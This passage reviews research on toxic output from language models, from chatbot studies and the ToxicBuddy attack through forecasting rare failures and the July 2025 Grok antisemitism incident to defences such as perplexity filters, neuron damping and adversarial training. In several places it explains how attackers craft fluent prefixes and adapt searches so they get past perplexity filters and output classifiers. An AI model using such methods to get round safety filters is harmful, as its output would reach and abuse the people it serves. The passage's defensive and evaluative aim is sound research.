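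Chatbots can also give toxic replies to real, non-toxic comments. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent comments from 4chan's politics board and four Reddit communities to two open chatbots, a small BlenderBot and TwitterBot. With the Reddit comments, between 0.45% and 1.46% of all exchanges paired a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply. With the 4chan comments, the figure was 5.21% for BlenderBot and 2.68% for TwitterBot.

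Both chatbots were more likely to give toxic replies to toxic comments than to non-toxic ones. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 11% of toxic comments and 7% of non-toxic ones. For TwitterBot, the rates were about 15% and 4%. Toxic replies to toxic comments made up 3.17% of BlenderBot's exchanges, and toxic replies to non-toxic comments made up a larger share because most of the comments were non-toxic.

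Questions triggered toxic replies from the chatbots more often than other sentences did, and so did sentences about race and politics. Some of the questions were bland. When asked what a conversation had been about, BlenderBot replied that it was about how bad a person the user was. Perspective API rated other questions as harmless when they were not. It gave a toxicity score of just 0.31 to one that asked whether a man was for "us" or for the Jews.

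Si and colleagues then used these accidental cases to build an attack called ToxicBuddy. They trained GPT-2 on the non-toxic comments that had produced toxic replies from TwitterBot, and had it write 3,000 new ones. With these comments, 23.5% of exchanges with TwitterBot paired a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply. Starting each generated comment with one of 30 common three-word openings, such as "why do people", raised this to 32.6%. So a few everyday words at the start of a question can make a toxic reply more likely, although some of the openings were hostile, and GPT-2 chose the rest of each question to fit the opening.

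The same comments worked less well on three chatbots that ToxicBuddy had not learned from, with rates of 3.3% to 8.3%. These were still above the 2.0%, 3.5% and 1.7% for attacks written by people, but the measure favours ToxicBuddy because it counts only exchanges that begin with a non-toxic comment, and many of the human attacks were themselves toxic. ToxicBuddy also did better on all three chatbots when a separate safety classifier judged the replies regardless of the comment, but by fewer percentage points, especially on DialoGPT. With the three-word openings, DialoGPT's rate rose from 8.3% to 10.7% as measured by Perspective API, but the share of its replies that the safety classifier labelled unsafe fell from 3.7% to 3.3%.

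### Rare replies at scale

A better-behaved model's typical rate can be so low that a test misses it. Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic reply once in 100,000 times and writes ten million replies. About 100 of them will be toxic, with no attacker involved. A tester who checked 10,000 replies before release would have had a 90% chance of finding no toxic ones. Ten thousand clean replies are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 toxic replies in ten million.

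Zhang and colleagues found 13 flagged replies among 52,002 from GPT-4. At that rate, ten million replies would include about 2,500 flagged ones, though not all of those would be unwanted abuse.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. They estimate p(x), the probability that a prompt produces a bad reply, instead of recording whether a single reply was bad. A prompt that fails once in 500 tries usually looks safe after one reply, but its p(x) still helps predict what worse prompts might do. They then ask how the highest p(x) grows as the number of prompts increases.

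They found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts often shrinks −log p for the worst prompt by about the same factor. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a p of 10⁻³ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻². Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If the pattern continues, it will fall to about 1.33 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.89 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 prompts would therefore have predicted a much worse prompt later, even though none in the test failed more than 1% of the time.

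The experiments covered instructions for making dangerous substances, and power-seeking and similar choices, not toxicity. For dangerous instructions, 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for the worst prompt, the average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one particular sentence, which takes a single forward pass to compute. A toxicity forecast would need many scored replies to each prompt, because abuse can take many forms.

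Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Across many prompts, the chance of at least one harmful reply can approach 100% even if p(x), the chance for each prompt, is small. The highest p(x) among n random prompts lies between the average and the worst case over all possible prompts. It is a poor guide to how a model will respond to an optimised prompt, because forecasts based on random prompts assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test.

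### Does the worst case matter?

A sceptic can fairly say that a string nobody would type has no bearing on everyday use. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that optimisation can find examples of a behaviour that are too rare ever to occur in practice. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak to read insults has also chosen to read them, and can find plenty elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues call the harms they demonstrated "fairly benign" because the same kind of toxic text is available all over the internet.

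This argument works well for a private conversation with a user who wants abuse. It is weaker when a third party has supplied part of the prompt, and it fails when the reply is public. A very large service also receives so many prompts that some unlikely ones will turn up by accident, although a particular 20-token nonsense string still won't.

The remaining argument is that an attack shows what a model can still do after safety training. In *DecodingTrust*, for example, a few hostile instructions made GPT-4 write toxic text for practically every harmless prompt. A low typical rate in such a model depends on the text around the prompt staying the same, but operators often rewrite that text and can make mistakes.

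### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to an AFP report in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) puts the repetitions of one neo-Nazi trope at over 100 in an hour. As Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reported, Grok was answering users' prompts. Some of those users may have been trying to provoke it, but everyone on X could read the replies.

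xAI traced the posts to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which brought old instructions back into use. They stayed in place for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the part that lists the instructions xAI held responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer. The third asked for engaging replies like a human's. xAI said that it had identified these lines through experiments, including ones that removed parts of the instructions.

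Apart from the first, these lines look like ordinary advice for a social media account. But in a hostile thread, matching the tone means being hostile. According to the statement, the lines made Grok reinforce views that users had already expressed in the thread, "including any hate speech". The old instructions and the thread preceded the reply and together acted as an adversarial prefix, although nobody had searched for one. Some of that text came from other users, as in the third-party case.

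This is the company's own diagnosis. To check it, outsiders would need the same version of the model and the full instructions, with and without the three lines. Another change at about the same time may also have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That sentence resembles the first of the three lines that xAI blamed, but isn't one of them.

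xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. The distinction is useful for repairing the service, but it doesn't clear the model. The same instructions would have done much less damage to a model that refused to praise Hitler whatever tone it was asked to match. On xAI's account, Grok's typical toxicity rose overnight without any change to its weights, so a test from the week before would have described a different product.

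### The model and the product

xAI's first response was to work on what reached the public. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A check of this kind can make the product safer while the model stays the same. If a filter misses a share m(x) of the toxic replies to a prompt, then

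p(x) for the product = p(x) for the model × m(x)

If a model writes something toxic once in 1,000 replies and a filter catches 99% of those, toxic text gets past the filter once in 100,000 replies, the same rate as in the earlier example.

The filter may not reduce worst-case toxicity by the same factor. Its 99% catch rate is an average over ordinary toxic text, and an attacker can search for a prompt whose replies are both toxic and likely to get past the filter, such as insults in code words or in a language the filter handles poorly. If the model always responds to that prompt with such replies and the filter misses half of them, the product's worst-case toxicity is at least 50%, which is 50,000 times the typical rate of 1 in 100,000.

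Wolf and colleagues analyse a related safeguard, in which the product generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one. Under their assumptions, this adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt length that guarantees bad behaviour. If β is 5, choosing from 100 replies adds less than one sentence. A filter that can block every reply avoids this weakness, because it doesn't have to show any of the replies when all 100 are toxic.

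A developer's published safety figures, such as those in a new model's system card, are therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the filters were on. Results without filters matter to companies building their own products on the model, while results with filters matter to people using the developer's chatbot. Hateful and sexual content also need separate figures, since a service may allow erotic fiction but forbid slurs. If the prompts requested forbidden content, a low rate of toxic output shows that the model refuses such requests. It doesn't show that the model won't produce abuse in response to a harmless request.

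## Can a model be made to resist toxic prefixes?

Developers can screen the input, change the rule for picking each token, alter the model's internal calculations, train the model further, or block toxic text after the model has written it. Many of these defences reduce toxicity on ordinary prompts, and some also weaken particular prefixes. Lowering worst-case toxicity is harder, because an attacker can look for a new prefix once the defence is in place.

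### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter that averages over the whole message can miss a short trigger in a long message. Suppose a six-token trigger with a perplexity of 10 million comes before 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 39. Because perplexity is based on the average log probability, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 79. A *windowed* filter checks short stretches separately. A ten-token window containing the trigger and four ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 69,000, which is much easier to catch.

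In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), both kinds of filter caught every string made by an optimiser and let through every harmful request without one. But an attacker who knows about the filter can make the search favour fluent strings. When the researchers favoured fluency as strongly as they could without ruining the attack, almost all the strings passed the simple filter, though only 20% passed the windowed one.

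The filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every subject.

Readable attacks can get past a perplexity filter without special effort. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. The filter flagged none of the records at any threshold, although 346 of the attempts had succeeded. The paper measured compliance, not toxicity, but ASTPrompter's toxic prompts would probably pass too, since GPT-2 assigned them about the same probability as its own text.

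A perplexity filter blocks nonsense prefixes, so it lowers worst-case toxicity only if those are the most effective ones. For example, if the best nonsense prefix triggers toxic text 60% of the time and the best fluent one 35%, a perfect filter lowers the worst case to 35%. The filter hardly changes typical toxicity, because ordinary users rarely type nonsense prefixes.

### Masking the words behind a toxic reply

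The defence that Mehrabi and colleagues built for DialoGPT doesn't depend on how the attack looks. It starts from the reply and works backwards.

1. The chatbot drafts a reply, and a classifier called Toxic-bert checks it. If the reply passes, the chatbot sends it.
2. If the reply fails, the program finds the word that contributed most to the toxic label.
3. It then finds the word in the user's message that did most to produce that toxic word.
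4. It masks the word in the user's message, and the chatbot writes a new reply.
5. If the new reply also fails, the program masks more words and tries again.

For example, suppose a user asks "Why do clowns ruin parties?" and the draft calls clowns idiots. The program might trace "idiots" back to "ruin", and the chatbot would then answer the question with "ruin" masked.

According to Toxic-bert, the defence removed every toxic reply in the same 100 conversations the researchers used to test their attacks. Masking one word was enough, except in about 10% of cases involving UAT-LM, their more fluent six-token trigger, which needed up to three. But the program keeps masking words until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic, so a perfect score from Toxic-bert is weak evidence that the defence works.

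The researchers also applied one round of masking to GPT-2 and tested it on RealToxicityPrompts. The number of toxic texts fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, the classifier that guided the defence, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to Toxic-bert. One round also cut toxic replies to the researchers' own hand-written attacks by 70%, although those attacks had rarely worked before masking.

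The defence even worked better than masking the attacker's trigger words, which a real defender wouldn't know. In some attacks, the words that followed the trigger did more to provoke the toxic reply than the trigger itself.

The researchers tested how masking affects the quality of a conversation by comparing it with a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2020, which changes the subject whenever a reply is toxic. Crowdworkers rated 27 conversations for each defence. They gave masking the highest scores for fluency and relevance, and mostly rated its relevance as moderate to good. Changing the subject removed toxicity very reliably but scored poorly on relevance. Masking still has a drawback, because the chatbot ignores part of what the user said.

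This defence checks every reply, so it can lower both typical and worst-case toxicity. Like an output filter, it depends on the accuracy of its classifier. Mehrabi and colleagues also warn that it may fail when no single word makes a reply toxic. Their automatic attacks targeted the undefended chatbot, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a search designed to beat it.

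### Steering away from a toxic prefix

A toxicity-inducing prefix can itself be part of a defence. PREADD, the method by Pei and colleagues, runs the model twice for each new token, once on the prompt alone and once with a prefix that encourages toxic text. It then adjusts the score of each possible token x:

score(x) = log p(x | prompt) + α × [ log p(x | prefix, prompt) − log p(x | prompt) ]

The part in square brackets is positive for tokens that the prefix makes more likely. With α = 1, the formula gives the same result as simply adding the prefix. The researchers set α to −1, which pushes the output in the opposite direction and makes each token's probability proportional to

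p(x | prompt)² / p(x | prefix, prompt)

Suppose only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Prompt alone | With toxic prefix | Result of the formula | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 20% | 40% | 0.100 | 9% |
| A polite word | 30% | 20% | 0.450 | 38% |
| "and" | 50% | 40% | 0.625 | 53% |

The insult becomes less than half as likely, while "and" changes little.

Pei and colleagues tested two versions on OPT-6.7B, using 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the 1,000 most toxic ones. One version always used the same prefix, and the other chose the sentence most similar to each prompt from a bank of 1,000 very toxic sentences. They also tested FUDGE, which steers each token with a separately trained classifier. The table shows average toxicity scores.

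| Method | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD, same prefix | 0.134 | 0.299 |
| PREADD, matched prefix | 0.122 | 0.326 |

PREADD lowered toxicity by between 12% and 20%, depending on the version and the prompts. On the most toxic prompts, human raters judged 44% of the texts toxic when PREADD used the same prefix throughout, compared with 56% without PREADD. The share they found fluent fell from 62% to 57%, but with 400 texts per method, that difference could be due to chance. PREADD roughly doubles the computation because the model has to run twice for every token.

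These results concern natural prompts, so they mostly show an effect on typical toxicity. An attacker's prefix could weaken PREADD by making toxic text likely in both runs, which leaves little difference to subtract. For example, if an insult has a probability of 90% on the attacker's prompt and 95% with the defender's prefix added, and only one other token is possible, PREADD lowers it only to about 81%.

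### Turning down toxic neurons

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, change the model itself. A neuron is a unit in the network that outputs a single number, and some neurons respond more strongly to toxic text than to other text. Their method, AurA, finds these neurons with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. It measures each neuron's AUROC, which is the chance that a random toxic comment produces a stronger response than a random non-toxic one. It then multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

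1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and one that perfectly separates toxic from non-toxic comments keeps none. The developer can build these changes into the weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

Turning neurons down works much better than switching them off. Setting all the selected neurons in MPT-7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 6 to over 1,000. AurA, which turns neurons down instead, raised it by only 0.34.

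AurA is one of the few defences here that researchers tested with toxic instructions placed before the prompt. Suau and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions for Falcon-7B-instruct and measured toxicity probability using 25 continuations per prompt. AurA reduced this probability by a factor of 2 on average and by up to 2.51. The table shows results for four of the 12 instructions and for prompts with no instruction.

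| Instruction before the prompt | Without AurA | With AurA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 17.5% |
| Say nothing nice | 68.4% | 27.2% |
| Be thoughtless and disrespectful | 80.9% | 35.4% |
| Be as harmful and unethical as possible | 86.0% | 61.2% |
| Sound combative, unethical and foolish | 76.7% | 69.7% |

With 10 of the 12 instructions, toxicity fell below 38.5%, the original model's level without any instruction. The other two are in the last rows of the table. Suau and colleagues suggest that these two instructions ask for unethical and foolish text, which the comments used to find the neurons may not represent well.

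An attacker would choose one of those two. The highest toxicity probability for any of the 12 instructions fell only from 86.0% to 69.7%, a factor of 1.2, while toxicity without an instruction fell by a factor of 2.2. AurA therefore helped much more in the typical case than in the worst case. The researchers wrote all the instructions by hand, so a search against the modified model might find something stronger.

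As a side effect, AurA lowered Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of this drop came from longer answers that contained the right words but didn't match the expected answer exactly. Allowing for these, the drop was about nine points.

### Removing toxic directions

Toxicity may depend on patterns across many neurons. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, look for these patterns in the model's last layer. They have the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, then remove one token at a time from each continuation to see which ones make it toxic. For each of those tokens, they calculate how its probability changes with the last layer's representation. They combine these gradients to find a few shared directions, and remove part of the representation that lies along them:

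h_new = h − βPh

Here h is the representation, P picks out the part in the toxic directions, and β sets how much of that part to remove. For example, if h is (4, 3), the toxic direction is the first coordinate, and β is 0.5, then the new representation is (2, 3).

The method lowered Mistral-7B's average toxicity score from 0.504 to 0.314 and raised its perplexity from 7.7 to 9.2. When the researchers used it only where a classifier predicted toxic text, the score fell further, to 0.286, with a perplexity of 8.6. But the method barely lowered GPT-2 Medium's score, from 0.543 to 0.539. Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have too little capacity for this kind of control.

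The main toxicity tests used the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that are most likely to lead to toxic text, not optimised prefixes. The method helped with these difficult natural prompts, but worst-case toxicity remains unmeasured. Someone with the weights could run a gradient search for toxic prefixes through the modified layer, because the change is a simple calculation.

Changing a model too strongly can also make it look safe because it no longer writes sensible text. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports one setting in which toxicity fell to zero while perplexity rose by 9,275, and it attributes the zero to incoherent output. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found that apparent improvements from editing what a model has learned frequently came from degenerate text, and that the results depended heavily on the settings. The editing methods were often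 less effective when applied to several unsafe behaviours together, and they worked in only some languages.

### Training on known attacks

The prompts found in a toxicity test can also serve as training data. Hardy and colleagues tried this with ASTPrompter, the attacker they had trained to find likely prompts. They gave the same Reddit comments to ASTPrompter and to an untrained model, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 favour the untrained model's text over the attacker's. GPT-2 learned to avoid writing like the attacker, but it did not see examples of good replies to an attack.

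Across four tests, the average toxicity of GPT-2's replies fell by about 45%. In the most toxic test, it fell from 0.367 to 0.216. The combined score for the prompt and reply barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.973, because the attacker's words were themselves so toxic.

Hardy and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the improved GPT-2. Their results show that the model became more resistant to attackers like the earlier ones, but a new attacker might find other prompts that work. The test also doesn't measure how toxic the model's text typically is, since every prompt came from an attack.

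Developers can intervene earlier, when the model first learns from web text. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output. Deleting the most harmful examples worked poorly in a preliminary test with a standard version of this estimate. Removing half of the training data lowered toxicity by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse.

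Their method keeps the documents but penalises the model for predicting the harmful tokens, which make up at most 2% of the data:

loss = − Σ log p(other tokens) + λ × Σ log p(harmful tokens)

Training lowers the loss by making harmful tokens less probable and all other tokens more probable. Coalson and colleagues report up to ten times less toxicity than with ordinary training, and up to three times less than with DPO or a method that steers each token. They also report that their models resist adversarial attacks better. These results suggest that the method reduces both typical and worst-case toxicity, but the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained on only one billion tokens.

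### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training instead of collecting attacks once. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is the input, δ is a change the attacker can make to it, and L is a loss that is high when the model behaves badly. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights to make that change less damaging. This targets worst-case behaviour directly, but only for the changes allowed during training.

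Running a full token search at every training step would take too much computation, so newer methods change the embeddings directly. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach with WARDEN, which gives harder examples more weight. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 11. With equal weights, the average loss is 2. Doubling the hard example's weight from 10% to 20% raises the average to 3, and training then does more to reduce the loss on that example.

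Other methods change the model's internal states instead of its input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation and doesn't retrain all the weights. It reports that the defence works best when it covers several tokens at the end of the text and avoids the final layers.

It is unclear how much this training protects against a toxic prefix, because a prefix adds whole tokens, which may change the model's calculations far more than the small changes used in training. Some of the training may also go toward embeddings that match no token. WARDEN targets harmful behaviour in general, so it is only indirect evidence about toxicity.

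### Attackers who adapt

Defences tested only against fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt. Suppose a* is the most effective prefix on the original model, and T(a) is the toxicity of the defended model with prefix a. Testing the old prefix again measures T(a*), but the worst case is

max over a of T(a) ≥ T(a*)

In AurA's results for 12 instructions, the instruction that was most effective on the original Falcon produced a toxicity probability of 61.2% after the defence, but another still reached 69.7%. A tester who tried only the first would have missed the second. Similarly, the preference-trained Llama 2-7B resisted suffixes from other models but not those found on Llama 2-7B itself.

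An adaptive test must run a new search against the whole defended system and measure how toxic its output becomes. If the product has a perplexity filter and an output classifier, the search must look for prefixes that get past both. The defended and undefended versions need the same search budget, and the final score should use new prompts and a classifier that neither the defence nor the search used. The test also needs ordinary prompts to show whether typical toxicity has fallen and whether the model still gives useful answers.

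*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, REPO, that comes close to making a model resist toxic prefixes. REPO trains on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier uses the model's representation of each token to predict which kind of continuation the token belongs to. Training changes the model until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two, while keeping the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to those of the original model. Because this applies to every token, REPO might avoid the weakness of safety training that changes only the first few words.

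On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score for the prompts and toxic text in the researchers' dataset was 0.096 with REPO, compared with 0.151 with DPO. The researchers then used a version of GCG to optimise adversarial prefixes against each defended model. It searched for prefixes that made the model's internal representations resemble those of the original, undefended model, which would undo the defence without changing the weights. Ordinary GCG instead searches for text that makes the model start its reply by agreeing.

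They also tried to bring back the toxicity by training the defended models further, on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 non-toxic ones. This test matters most for open models, because a chatbot user can't change the weights.

According to the paper's abstract, REPO stopped both kinds of attack where existing methods failed, although elsewhere the paper describes its robustness only as "competitive". This result is stronger evidence of lower worst-case toxicity than a test with old prefixes would be. However, the experiments covered only two small versions of GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model, and a search that optimised toxicity directly might find prefixes that the paper's search missed.
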